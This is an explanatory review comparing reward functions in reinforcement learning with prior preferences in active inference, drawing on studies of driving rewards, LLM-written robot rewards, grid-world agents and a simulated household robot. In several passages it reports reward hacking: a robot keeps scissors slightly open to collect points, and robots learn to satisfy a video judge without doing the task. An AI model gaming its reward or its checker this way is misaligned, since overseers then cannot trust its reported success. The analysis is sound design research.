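Participants also passed over better reward functions during trial and error. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed with them. When they changed the learning rate or the discount factor, the new rankings had almost no relation to the old ones, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. A reward function that works in testing may therefore fail after a change unrelated to the goal.

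### Better to crash than to stay parked

Published reward functions have similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars. Thirteen of the papers used shaping terms, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

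For nine of the papers, Knox and colleagues could compare the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the total for one that stays parked. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions. This mistake is easy to make when choosing weights. For example, if a hypothetical car earns 1 point for every 100 m and loses 10 for a collision, it scores 40 by crashing after 5 km and 0 by staying parked.

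Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before it would earn more reward by staying parked. Under all nine reward functions, it could crash at least as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, according to a rough estimate, although one function was meant for a racing video game. They saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the cars' learned behaviour, perhaps because the designers had tuned such behaviour away. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards apart from these manual checks.

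A prior preference can easily have the same flaw. If a designer assigns probabilities of 0.90 to arriving, 0.09 to staying parked and 0.01 to crashing, the order is right, but staying parked diverges from this preference by 2.41. Setting off diverges less, and so is chosen, unless the chance of a crash is above about 65%. To keep the car parked when that chance is 1 in 1,000, with arriving still ten times as probable as staying parked, the designer would have to give crashing a probability of roughly 1 in 10^1000. The alternative is to rate staying parked almost as highly as arriving, which few people would think of doing.

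### Help with the weights

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool for reward designers, a score from −1 to 1 that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. Eleven practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions for the food-and-water game, and seeing the score raised their success in picking good ones by 41%.

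In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task: choosing the weights for eight ready-made reward terms in Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land on a pad between two flags. Five people worked without the score and six had it, and both groups adjusted the weights more than 40 times on average. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time for the group without the score and 63% of the time for the group with it. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

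### Rewards written by language models

Many designers now leave reward design to a language model. Eureka, an early example, used GPT-4 to write reward functions as code and reached the level of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments, according to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026). The model reads a description of the task and proposes several reward functions. The system trains a robot on each and keeps the best function, which the model then revises using the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which eight proposed reward functions for pressing a button led to success rates from 0% to 89%.

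Newer systems do better. In *RF-Agent* (2026), rewards written with a small language model beat human experts' rewards on nearly all tasks. On some tasks where human-written rewards already worked well, such as stacking blocks, Eureka scored less than half the human result.

Language models also make familiar mistakes when they write rewards. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined the rewards that two systems wrote for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. Of Eureka's rewards, 21.2% gave the robot nothing useful to learn from, and 10.4% let it score highly while failing the task. The figures for a newer system, URDP, were 12.6% and 4.7%. In one task, the robot had to open a pair of scissors, but the language model rewarded it for keeping them open, so the robot held them slightly open and kept collecting points.

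Yang and colleagues reduce such errors by first learning, from 14 other tasks, which parts of a reward affect success. A language model then used this information to write rewards for six new tasks without trial and error, with an average success rate of 0.85. The rate fell to 0.09 when the language model's own guesses about what affects success replaced the learned information.

A robot may score highly on its reward and still behave badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published systems and tested 30 design choices, only four of which clearly helped. Of 67 humanoid controllers that learned from model-written rewards, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. In another test, a robot meant to scratch a simulated patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause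 severe pain.

The only two raters were both authors, but a simple check supports their judgement. They programmed one humanoid to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both scored about as well as the learned controllers on tasks that called for walking or crawling. So the benchmark's own reward was wrong, and a better search for rewards would not have revealed it.

### Goals in words and judges on video

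A vision-language-action model lets the designer skip the reward function. It is a neural network, trained mostly on recorded demonstrations, that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs the robot's movements. An instruction is even easier to write than three probabilities, but the robot's response depends on the demonstrations, and the designer can't see directly how the model weighs dropping the cup against moving it slowly.

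Robots that learn from demonstrations often need further training, which can again depend on rewards. A person can provide these by watching each attempt and marking it as a success or a failure. In *RoboReward* (2026), training with such marks raised a real arm's success rate from 5% to 75% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 90% at opening a drawer, over 20 trials each. Replacing the person with a vision-language model trained to judge robot videos produced much of the same improvement.

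The judge needs suitable training, however. *Large Reward Models* (2026) used video judges to decide how much weight each piece of demonstration data should get. Real robots then attempted each task 60 times:

| Task | Demonstrations alone | With a general-purpose judge | With a specially trained judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giraffe in bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can on cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
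| Open drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The general-purpose judge made performance worse on two of the tasks, although it did best on the tissue task. A robot can also learn to get a passing verdict from its judge without doing the task. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of such judges, points out that the evidence that each judge resists this comes from its own developers. It proposes having a panel of unfamiliar judges review the attempts that a robot's own judge passed, and counting how many they reject.

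### No such study of preferences

There seems to be no comparable user study or audit of people writing prior preferences, but active inference researchers recognise that writing them is a problem. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) calls the ambiguity of the prior preference a common limitation of earlier work. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) makes defining prior preferences a step in designing an interactive system, and leaves the question of how to elicit and calibrate them to future research. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), the designer has to decide how strongly the agent prefers a goal and whether the goal changes between time steps. Reward designers face much the same decisions when they set weights and add shaping terms.

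We don't know how many of the 30 people in the study by Booth and colleagues would have succeeded with four probabilities instead of four rewards. They might have found probabilities more natural, since most of them were already rating states. But they might also have set the precision too low, a mistake that reward designers can't make. We can't tell from successful robots, because their preferences are usually written by specialists who can keep adjusting them until the robot works.

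The experiment would be easy to run with the same grid and the same hour. A fair comparison would also have to count the work of building the generative model, since the agents in the original study could learn without one.

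## One goal written four ways in a grid world

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri tested how much the choice of prior preference matters to an agent by giving simulated agents the same goal in four forms and comparing how well they learned to reach it. Nobody seems to have tested how well people write such preferences.

The world is a three-by-three grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, with no obstacles in the way. It can move up, down, left or right, and each episode lasts four moves. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible sequences, and the agent scores each one as a policy. The six sequences with two moves right and two moves down, in any order, succeed, and the other 250 fail.

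The agent always observes which cell it is in, but at first it doesn't know what its moves do. It has to learn, for example, that "right" leads from the top left cell to the top middle one. From a given cell, each move always has the same result. Torresan and his co-authors trained ten agents for 200 episodes with each form of the goal.

### Hard, soft and shaped preferences

The four forms combine two choices. The preference can be hard, with a single target cell, or soft, with a probability that falls with distance from the target. The designer can keep the same preference for the whole episode or write a separate one for each time step, which is called goal shaping. Goal shaping in effect gives the agent a complete route, because it sets a particular cell to aim for after every move.

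Hard preferences with goal shaping worked best. From episode 8 onwards, all ten agents reached the corner every time. Agents with soft preferences and goal shaping took longer to learn, and some still missed the corner in several episodes after the main learning phase ended around episode 17.

Without goal shaping, both groups learned more slowly. Their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, after which at least six of the ten agents in each group reached the corner in most episodes. The drop was smaller with hard preferences, but these agents did slightly worse overall. They spent 14.2% of their time steps in the goal cell, compared with 15% for agents with soft preferences. An agent can occupy that cell for at most one of the five time steps in an episode, so these figures correspond to success in about 71% and 75% of episodes. With ten agents in each group,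 that difference is too small to show which kind of preference is better.

Agents predictably do well when the designer has planned the route for them. The other agents' late failures are harder to understand, because these agents had already reached the corner many times.

### Why an unexplored policy can score well

Torresan and colleagues trace the failures to the risk term in expected free energy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hard preference without goal shaping gives the goal cell a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight cells 0.01.

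The agent has learned one of the six successful routes. It predicts with certainty that it will be off the goal after the first three moves and on it after the fourth. Each step off the goal has a risk of ln(1/0.01) = 4.61, and the last step has a risk of ln(1/0.92) = 0.08, so the total is about 13.9.

Now take a policy that the agent has hardly tried. It has no idea where these moves lead, so at every step it gives each of the nine cells a probability of 1/9. The risk of one step is

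(1/9) ln[(1/9)/0.92] + (8/9) ln[(1/9)/0.01] = 1.91

and the total over four steps is about 7.6. Lower is better, so the agent rates a policy it knows nothing about above a route that it knows will succeed. If it scored both by expected log preference, as a reward maximiser would, the order would reverse. The known route would get −13.9 and the unexplored policy −16.4, and here higher is better.

The two scores differ by the entropy of the predictions. As Millidge and colleagues show, an agent that minimises this kind of divergence tries to keep a broad range of possible futures while it pursues its goal. A uniform belief over nine cells has an entropy of 2.20, which lowers the risk by 8.8 over four steps. The known route gets no reduction because the agent is certain where it leads. The uncertainty in the grid comes entirely from the agent's ignorance, whereas the result of the robot arm's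 cup toss in the earlier example was random.

The discount therefore disappears when the agent tries the policy. If the moves keep the agent off the goal throughout, the risk rises to 18.4, and the successful route looks better again. Something similar happened in the experiment without goal shaping, where the risk of the policies rose for about the first 60 episodes and then levelled off. Some failing policies stayed more probable than the successful ones for much longer, and their probability began to fall only around episode 160.

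Torresan and colleagues interpret the effect as an implicit drive to explore. Their agents already have an explicit one, because expected free energy also includes novelty terms, which favour policies that should help the agent learn what its moves do. The calculation above omits these terms. They would favour the unexplored policy even more, so the agent's uncertainty would count in that policy's favour twice. This may be useful early on, when the agent needs to learn how the grid works, but after it has found a reliable route, the extra exploration reduces the number of successful episodes.

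The agents still succeeded most of the time, for two reasons. They weigh each policy by its variational free energy as well as its expected free energy, and vague predictions raise the variational part. As in the standard scheme, they also choose each move by the combined probability of all the policies in which it comes next, rather than following the most probable policy. All six successful policies begin with a move right or down, so their probabilities add up in favor of those moves even when a failing policy is the most probable one. In individual agents without goal shaping, the probability of wrong moves rose and fell in cycles, and occasionally a wrong move became slightly more probable than the correct ones.

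### The same calculation for all four forms

The other forms of the goal need a few more invented numbers. For a soft preference, suppose the probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each move's distance from the target. The goal cell then gets 0.44 and the starting cell 0.008. For goal shaping, suppose the targets run along the top row and then down the right-hand side. This gives the following totals for risk over four steps:

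| Preference | Known route that reaches every target | Unexplored policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard, no goal shaping | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| Soft, no goal shaping | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Soft, with goal shaping | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Hard, with goal shaping | 0.3 | 7.6 |

Only hard preferences with goal shaping favored the known route. The experiment gave the same result. Only the group with hard preferences and goal shaping had a successful policy with both the lowest expected free energy and the lowest variational free energy. In the group with soft preferences and goal shaping, the risks of all the policies were between 2 and 4 and did not clearly separate successful policies from failed ones. The agent is in exactly one cell after each move, so a confident prediction can never match a preference that spreads its probability over several cells.

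Torresan and colleagues suggest that softer preferences can limit the problem when there is no goal shaping. The invented numbers don't support this, since softening the preference lowers both scores and slightly widens the gap between them, from 6.3 to 6.8. However, the real agents were rarely as uncertain as a uniform belief implies, and a different soft preference could give a different result. Still, the experiment's result of 75% against 71% is weak evidence for the suggestion.

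Sharpening the preference eventually works because it shrinks the bonus for uncertainty, as Wei shows. In the example without goal shaping, however, the known route overtakes a completely unexplored policy only when the preference gives each cell off the goal a probability below about 1 in 7 million. A designer would probably already consider 0.92 for the corner and 0.01 for each other cell a strong preference.

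### What goal shaping costs

The agents with goal shaping found one successful policy and kept repeating it, so they learned less about the rest of the grid. The agents without it made more mistakes, but they eventually discovered all six routes and learned more about what each move does. Torresan and colleagues think the agents without goal shaping might cope better if a route were blocked, but didn't test this.

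Goal shaping can also mislead an agent that knows the grid perfectly. Suppose that, in the example with targets along the top row and down the right-hand side, a wall blocks the last move, from the cell above the goal into the goal. The agent can still reach the goal by moving right, down, down and right, but it then misses two of the intermediate targets, for a total risk of 9.4. If it follows the first three targets and stops at the wall, it misses only the last one and the total is 4.9, so an agent that minimises risk stops next to the goal.

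With the unshaped hard preference, the successful route scores 13.9 and stopping at the wall scores 18.4, so the same agent would go round it. The designer wanted the agent in the corner but specified a route there, so the agent fails when a wall blocks that route. This resembles the mistake that left a robot arm holding its brick instead of stacking it, and the remedy is similar too. The designer can strengthen the last preference relative to the others, here by cutting the probability of each cell off the goal from 0.01 to about 0.0001. But that means adjusting weights until the agent behaves correctly, as reward designers do.

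### Dense rewards, sparse rewards and shaping

Torresan and colleagues write that specifying a preference "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". They compare soft preferences with dense rewards, which give an agent feedback at many points along the way, and hard preferences with sparse rewards, which it gets only on success. They also say that goal shaping can be understood like reward shaping. They conclude that active inference and reinforcement learning have more in common than people often claim, and that what we call the learning signal may matter less than how cleverly the agent uses it.

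These researchers build active inference agents, so their view counts against the claim that preferences eliminate the need for reward design. They still think a preference distribution can help people design behaviour transparently. That is plausible in a grid of nine cells, although even here, finding out that 0.92 was too weak required a calculation.

The comparison with dense and sparse rewards is imperfect. Softening a preference also gives exploration more weight, which has no equivalent in an ideal reward maximiser. Agents with hard preferences learned almost as well as agents with soft ones, whereas the brick-stacking arm learned almost nothing from its sparse reward. Perhaps planning and curiosity make up for the lack of feedback. But the grid is also very easy, since an agent that moved at random would reach the corner about once in 43 episodes. The experiment didn't include a reinforcement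 learning agent, so we can't tell how much the preferences helped.

### A guarantee that rewards have

Reward designers can shape a reward in a way that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for what they called potential-based shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the theorem and its conditions. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds a bonus to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′:

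bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. If the potential of a cell is 4 minus its distance from the goal, and there is no discounting, the agent gains a point for each move towards the goal and loses a point for each move away. The potential has to return to zero when the episode ends, so the agent then loses whatever it has gained.

The bonuses add up to zero on every route, so they can't make one route better than another, and the agent gains nothing by going round in circles. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Müller and Kudenko explain that if the last state keeps its potential, the leftover bonus biases the total and could change the best policy, so the final step has to cancel it. The theorem also shows that if a designer knows nothing about the task's rewards or how actions change the world, no other form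 of bonus based on moves between states is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A later extension covers potentials that change between time steps, as the targets in goal shaping do.

An ordinary bonus for reaching a milestone has no such guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a bonus the agent can collect only once can change which routes it prefers. Goal shaping works like a series of milestone bonuses that are never cancelled later. In the example, six routes to the corner are equally good, but the shaped preference assigns a risk of 0.3 to one of them and 13.9 to the route down the left side and along the bottom.

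There seems to be no published theorem on which intermediate preferences are safe to add. The nearest result is the proof by Da Costa and colleagues that active inference maximises reward when the preference is sharp enough. It gives a condition under which an agent will pursue the goal as written, including any bad route written into it. The proof also doesn't cover the agents in the grid, which had to learn what their moves do and planned four steps ahead with the standard scheme.

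Translating the reward theorem directly doesn't help much. Without discounting, potential-based shaping adds Φ(s) when the agent enters a cell and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. If the designer writes both into the log preference for that cell, they cancel and leave the preference unchanged. So this kind of shaping neither harms nor helps an agent that scores whole routes. It helps reinforcement learning agents because they haven't yet learned each state's long-term value. Bahrpeyma describes a proof that, for a simple form of Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of those values.

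Even for rewards, a shaping method can be safe without being helpful. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several safe methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. None of them beat an agent with an ordinary curiosity bonus, which has no safety guarantee. The paper then introduced a method that does better. It estimates the values of the task reward and the bonus separately, and changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which action looks best.

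A designer could apply this idea to preferences by keeping the final goal as a separate, unshaped preference. Before using the shaped preference, the designer would check that the best policy under it is also among the best under the unshaped one. Policies would be scored there by expected log preference, so that uncertainty about outcomes doesn't raise a policy's score. This check would catch the agent that stops at the wall, provided that the model includes the wall. Checking all 256 policies takes a computer almost no time.

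### Beyond nine cells

Such a check becomes impractical in a larger world. Crossing a grid of ten cells by ten from corner to corner takes 18 moves, so there are about 69 billion possible sequences to check. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) describes grid-world agents that learn their own prior preferences instead of receiving only a goal state. These agents can then solve the task without a computationally intensive search through future actions.

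In the grid world, the designer also avoids most of the difficulties of a real robot. The agent observes its position perfectly, so it never has to infer it from an unreliable sensor. The preferences are over states, which are easy to specify because each one is a cell in the grid. Torresan and colleagues leave preferences over observations, such as camera images, to future work. Intermediate goals are also easy to write because the designer can draw the six routes on paper. For a robot arm, the designer would have to supply a series of poses and make sure that the arm can move from each one to the next.

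## Target poses for a household robot in simulation

In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025) wrote series of poses like this for a simulated household robot and compared its performance with that of robots trained on rewards. The robot is a Fetch, with a wheeled base, an arm with seven joints, a two-fingered gripper, and cameras that record colour and depth.

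The robot works in simulated apartments from a benchmark that *Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) introduced to test household robots. In the TidyHouse task, the robot moves five objects to new places on tables and counters. In PrepareGroceries, it takes two objects out of an open fridge and puts another one in. In SetTable, it fetches a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge, puts both on a table, and shuts the drawer and the fridge. The robot receives the starting and target coordinates of each object.

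These coordinates specify the goal but give the robot little help in reaching it. Szot and colleagues tried to train a single policy for a whole task with reinforcement learning. Despite prolonged effort, they couldn't find a combined reward function and training scheme that made the robot string its skills together. Pezzato and colleagues, like others before them, split the tasks into skills such as picking and placing.

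### How a goal passes down the hierarchy

The robot has several generative models, arranged in levels. The action chosen at one level becomes the prior preference of the level below, and each lower level plans over a shorter period and in finer detail.

Suppose the robot has to move an apple from the counter to the table. The top level tracks whether the robot is at the counter, at the table or elsewhere, and whether the apple is on the counter, in the gripper or on the table. The robot starts elsewhere, so the top level selects the action of moving to the counter. This makes being at the counter the preferred outcome for the navigation level, which plans a route and passes down one waypoint at a time as a target for the wheels.

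When the robot arrives, the top level selects picking up the apple. The pick-and-place level then selects a direction of approach, which sets a target pose for the gripper. The bottom level, a whole-body controller, turns that pose into wheel and joint speeds. If the grasp fails, the pick-and-place level switches to another direction. If the robot drops the apple later, the top level detects that the gripper is empty and selects picking again.

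For navigation, Pezzato and colleagues used A\* instead of active inference, because the apartment doesn't change and the robot already knows where the objects are. A\* is a standard algorithm from 1968 that searches a map for the shortest route.

The hierarchy saves the designer from writing a separate preference for every joint at every moment. But a whole-body controller can't act on "pick" until somebody translates it into poses. Pezzato and colleagues wrote this translation by hand, as a fixed sequence of goals for each skill.

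### How a target pose becomes a movement

At the bottom level, each goal is an attractor prior. The controller has a belief μ about a quantity such as a joint angle or the position of the gripper, and the designer's target is μ\*. The attractor pulls the belief towards the target at the rate

f = κ(μ\* − μ)

The pull toward the target is proportional to the remaining distance, and the gain κ sets its strength. This pull equals the slope of the logarithm of a Gaussian centred on the target with precision κ, so the attractor is equivalent to a Gaussian preference.

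Here is one step with invented numbers. The elbow is at an angle of 0.50 radians, the robot's belief agrees with the sensor, and the target is 0.90. With κ = 0.5 per second, the belief moves at 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 radians per second. After a tenth of a second the belief is 0.52, but the elbow hasn't moved and the sensor still reads 0.50. The prediction error ε is the reading minus the belief, or −0.02. The controller changes the motor command a to reduce this error:

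da/dt = −(∂s/∂a) π ε

Here ∂s/∂a is the effect of the command on the sensor reading, and π is the precision the controller assigns to the joint sensors. If the command is a speed that lasts a tenth of a second, ∂s/∂a is 0.1. With π = 1,000, the command rises at a rate of 2, so after another tenth of a second it has gone from 0 to 0.20 radians per second. The elbow now turns as fast as the belief was moving and follows it towards the target, while the sensor readings keep the belief from getting far ahead of the elbow.

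The pull weakens as the elbow nears its target. If the elbow keeps up with the belief, the remaining distance halves about every 1.4 seconds but never reaches zero, so the designer also has to decide what distance counts as reaching the target.

The target can depend on the current belief instead of being a fixed number, so a designer can specify that the robot should keep one part of its arm vertical or face the place it is driving to. The arm's prediction errors also affect the wheels, so the base drives forward when the gripper's target is out of reach. Two weights determine how strongly the base responds.

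To keep the robot away from obstacles, the controller adds a push that starts when part of the arm comes within a distance γ of one. At distance d, its strength is

k(1/d − 1/γ)/d²

where k is another gain. With γ = 0.3 m and k = 0.001, the push is about 0.04 m/s at 20 cm and 0.67 m/s at 10 cm. A similar term keeps the joints away from their limits.

The obstacle's push and the target's pull can cancel out. Suppose the obstacle is directly between the gripper and a target 30 cm behind the obstacle, and κ is 1 per second. They balance when the gripper is about 11 cm from the obstacle, so the gripper stops there, much as the agent in the grid world stopped at the wall. The controller only follows the combined force and doesn't plan a way round. A designer can get the gripper past the obstacle by planning the route themselves and adding an intermediate pose to one side.

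Roboticists had already used hand-set attractors on physical robots. Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng (2019), in *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots*, made the humanoid robot iCub reach for points in space by pulling its belief about where its hand was towards them. The mean error was 0.67 cm, compared with 1.69 cm for the robot's standard method, which calculated joint angles from a model of the body and didn't correct them by sight. They tuned the sensor variances, action gains and speed limits by experiment, and considered this robot-specific engineering the biggest obstacle to using the method more generally.

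Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) showed in *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* that these controllers are directly related to PID control, a classic method in which one part of the command is proportional to the distance from the target.

### Picking up an object, pose by pose

The Pick skill consists of five steps:

1. Unfold the arm into a given joint configuration.
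2. Move the gripper to a pose above the object.
3. Move it to the grasp pose, and grasp the object once it is close enough.
4. Retreat to another pose with the object.
5. Fold the arm into a compact configuration.

PickFromFridge needs more steps because the robot has to open and close the door:

1. Unfold the arm.
2. Move the gripper in front of the door handle, and grasp the handle once it is close enough.
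3. Pull the door partly open along a circular path.
4. Draw the arm back.
5. Push the door fully open from behind, in a straight line.
6. Pick up the object with the steps of Pick.
7. Drive to the left of the door.
8. Push the door closed in a straight line.

The designers needed to know a lot about fridges to specify this sequence, and they couldn't have worked it out from the apple's coordinates alone. The circular path suits a hinged door, and driving to the left suits a door that opens to that side. The designers also had to realise that the robot could let go of a half-open door and push it the rest of the way.

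The sequence works like goal shaping, except that the robot moves on when it is close enough to a pose, not when a certain amount of time has passed. Altogether, Pezzato and colleagues chose:

- the five skills (Pick, Place, Move, PickFromFridge and PickFromDrawer) and the states that the top level keeps track of
- the poses and paths in each skill, and their order
- the gains of the attractors, the strength and range of the pushes, the precisions, and the weights that divide the work between arm and base
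- the thresholds for finishing a step, such as 0.8 m and 0.3 radians (about 17°) for driving to a place
- the directions of approach to try when picking or placing fails

The driving thresholds are loose because the base can still move while the arm reaches for an object. Pezzato and colleagues chose the parameters for attraction and avoidance by hand, stopping when the robot did well enough in their test cases. They suggest that an algorithm could optimise these parameters instead, and that another level in the hierarchy could make the transitions between poses smoother.

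### Completion rates

The main comparison is with the system in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022). Gu, Chaplot and colleagues wrote a reward function for each of seven skills, such as picking, opening a fridge and navigating, and trained the skills separately. A perfect task planner supplies the order in which to use them. According to Pezzato and colleagues, the combined system was the best on the benchmark at the time of their study.

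For the baseline, Gu and colleagues generated 6,400 training episodes per task and trained each skill for 100 million steps. At the benchmark's 30 steps per second, that is about 39 days of continuous operation per skill. Pezzato and colleagues report that they used no offline training and hand-tuned each of their skills over "just a handful of episodes".

| Task | Active inference | Multi-skill reinforcement learning |
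| --- | --- | --- |
| TidyHouse | 72.5% | 71% |
| PrepareGroceries | 77% | 64% |
| SetTable | 50% | 29% |
| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The difference in TidyHouse is too small to mean much over 100 episodes. The difference in SetTable is large, but it may exaggerate how much better the individual skills were, because a stage counts only if the robot has completed all the earlier ones, and SetTable has eight stages. If all the stages were equally difficult, a 50% completion rate would mean about 92% success per stage, and a 29% rate would mean about 86%.

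The result also depends on how unfamiliar the apartments are to the trained robot. The baseline's average of 54.7% is close to the 55.0% that Gu and colleagues reported for apartments with a new arrangement of large furniture. They reported 71.2% when the large furniture was arranged as in training and the objects were in new positions, which is higher than the active inference robot's 66.5%. The episodes differed, so this doesn't prove that the trained robot is better in familiar apartments, but the advantage of active inference may be limited to apartments that the training didn't cover.

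### What the robot did not have to work out

The benchmark's original rules require the robot to rely on its own sensors and forbid prebuilt maps. Pezzato and colleagues' robot used its cameras to map obstacles, but it also had a floor map for planning routes, and it knew the state of the doors and drawers without seeing them. The researchers acknowledge both and plan to remove them. The baseline had a perfect position sensor, but it worked from depth images and had no map when it was tested.

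This could explain part of the gap in SetTable, where the robot has to open and close things. It explains less in PrepareGroceries, where the fridge is already open, although the floor map may have helped there.

*Why Learn if You Can Infer*, an article from the researchers' employer, VERSES, offers some evidence that extra information isn't enough by itself. It adds a comparison with a classical planning system that had perfect knowledge of the scene's geometry, a perfect arm controller and perfect navigation. This system still did worse than active inference in TidyHouse and PrepareGroceries, and it couldn't attempt SetTable. The description matches a system that Szot and colleagues tested on the first version of the benchmark. If the figures come from that test, the planner's scores may be too low, because according to Gu and colleagues, that version included impossible episodes, most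 of which later updates removed.

VERSES also suggests that recovering from mistakes contributed to the result. The active inference robot picks up an object again after dropping it, while the baseline continues with its fixed plan. This is an advantage, but a designer could add the same checks and retries to skills learned from rewards.

The study doesn't test the same poses, map and retry rules with a conventional whole-body controller, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from active inference and how much came from good poses and better information. The comparison shows that a carefully designed active inference system can compete with trained skills in this simulator, but not that the system succeeded because its goals were written as preferences.

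Both systems also had an easier task than a real robot would, because the simulator simplifies grasping. If the gripper is within 15 cm of an object when the robot tries to grasp, the simulator snaps the object into the gripper, where it can't slip. So a target pose can be several centimetres off and still work. The simulator also counts an object as placed if it is within 15 cm of its goal, whichever way up it is.

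In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) rebuilt the three tasks with realistic grasping. They added handles to the fridge and drawers because the original physical models had none for a gripper to hold. The robots had to learn grasps that were stable and within reach, and the objects' shapes differed so much that the researchers trained a separate picking policy for each object. Anyone writing target poses for this version would need a suitable grasp for each shape, or a program to find one. Reinforcement learning required design work here too, since Shukla and colleagues wrote detailed rewards by hand.

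The need for a map may be easier to remove. *Online Structure Learning and Planning for Autonomous Robot Navigation using Active Inference* (de Tinguy, Verbelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores, maps and plans routes in unfamiliar places without a predefined map.

### Less training, but not clearly less to write

The reduction in training is large. It is harder to judge whether the designers also had less to specify, because neither team reports how many hours it spent writing and adjusting its goals.

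For Pick, Gu and colleagues wrote a reward with nine terms. The robot earns points for moving the gripper closer to the object, grasping the right object, bringing the gripper back to its resting position and finishing. It loses points for collisions, too much total collision force, grasping the wrong object, letting the object slip and every step it takes. Each term has a weight, and the designers also had to define success, which means holding the object with the gripper within 5 cm of its resting position.

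The five poses are easier to picture than the reward's nine weighted terms, but they describe much of the movement itself, whereas the reward describes what counts as progress and leaves the robot to discover the movements. *Why learn if you can infer?* (Pezzato, Buckley and Verbelen, 2024), which introduced the arm controller behind this system, acknowledges that learning is appealing because it spares engineers from hard-coding obstacle avoidance and calculating joint angles. The controller calculates the joint angles and keeps the arm away from obstacles, so the designer doesn't have to write every movement but still has to know how to open the fridge.

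Attractor priors do prevent one kind of reward error. An earlier navigation reward gave the robot points for turning to face its target, but only once it was within 0.9 m. Gu and colleagues point out that this could teach a robot to arrive backwards, because it would then get more points for turning around. An attractor gives no points for turning, so the controller gains nothing by creating an error and then correcting it. The controller reduces the present error without looking ahead, which prevents this problem but also makes it tend to get stuck behind obstacles.

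Poses are also much quicker to revise. When Gu and colleagues added a collision penalty to that navigation reward, the average completion rate in new layouts rose from 36.2% to 49.2%, but they had to retrain the navigation skill to find out. A designer who raises the pose above the object by 5 cm can see the effect in the next episode, which makes mistakes easier to find and fix, even if it doesn't reduce the number of choices. For a microwave with a push-button door, a reward designer would have to write another reward function and perhaps train for another 100 million steps. A designer using active inference would have to work out where to put the gripper and in what order, but could test the answer the same day.

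## Preferences set at run time by a behaviour tree or a user

The designers of the household robot fixed its target poses in advance. A program that tracks the task, or a user who wants the job done differently that day, can also change a preference while a robot works. Pezzato, Corbato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution*, used a program to set preferences for robots that handle products in shops. They noted that active inference with discrete actions lacked a systematic way to specify prior preferences that would carry over from one task to another. Their system takes its preferences from a behaviour tree, a tool many roboticists already use to organise a robot's actions.

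### Conditions, actions and ticks

A behaviour tree is a branching diagram of a task that a robot can run as a program. At regular intervals, the top of the tree sends a signal, called a tick, down the branches to the leaves. Each leaf is a condition or an action. A condition checks whether something is true, such as whether the robot is at the table, and returns success or failure. An action makes the robot do something and can also return "running" until it finishes.

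The nodes above the leaves determine where the tick goes next. A sequence goes through its branches from left to right and succeeds only if all of them do. A fallback also goes from left to right, but it stops at the first branch that succeeds or is still running. To get a robot to the table, a designer can write a fallback with the condition "at the table" on the left and the action "drive to the table" on the right. If the robot is already there, the condition succeeds and the robot stays where it is.

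Such a tree reacts quickly, but only to the problems its designer thought of. The designer has to add one branch for picking up an object the robot drops and another for moving a box that is in the way.

### A leaf that sets a preference

Pezzato and colleagues added a new type of leaf to behaviour trees, the prior node, which specifies a state to reach instead of an action. To send the robot to the table, the node sets the preference to [1, 0], where the first number is for being at the table and the second is for not being there. Active inference then chooses the action. The node returns "running" while the robot is on its way, "success" once the robot believes it has arrived, and "failure" if it can't find a way to get there.

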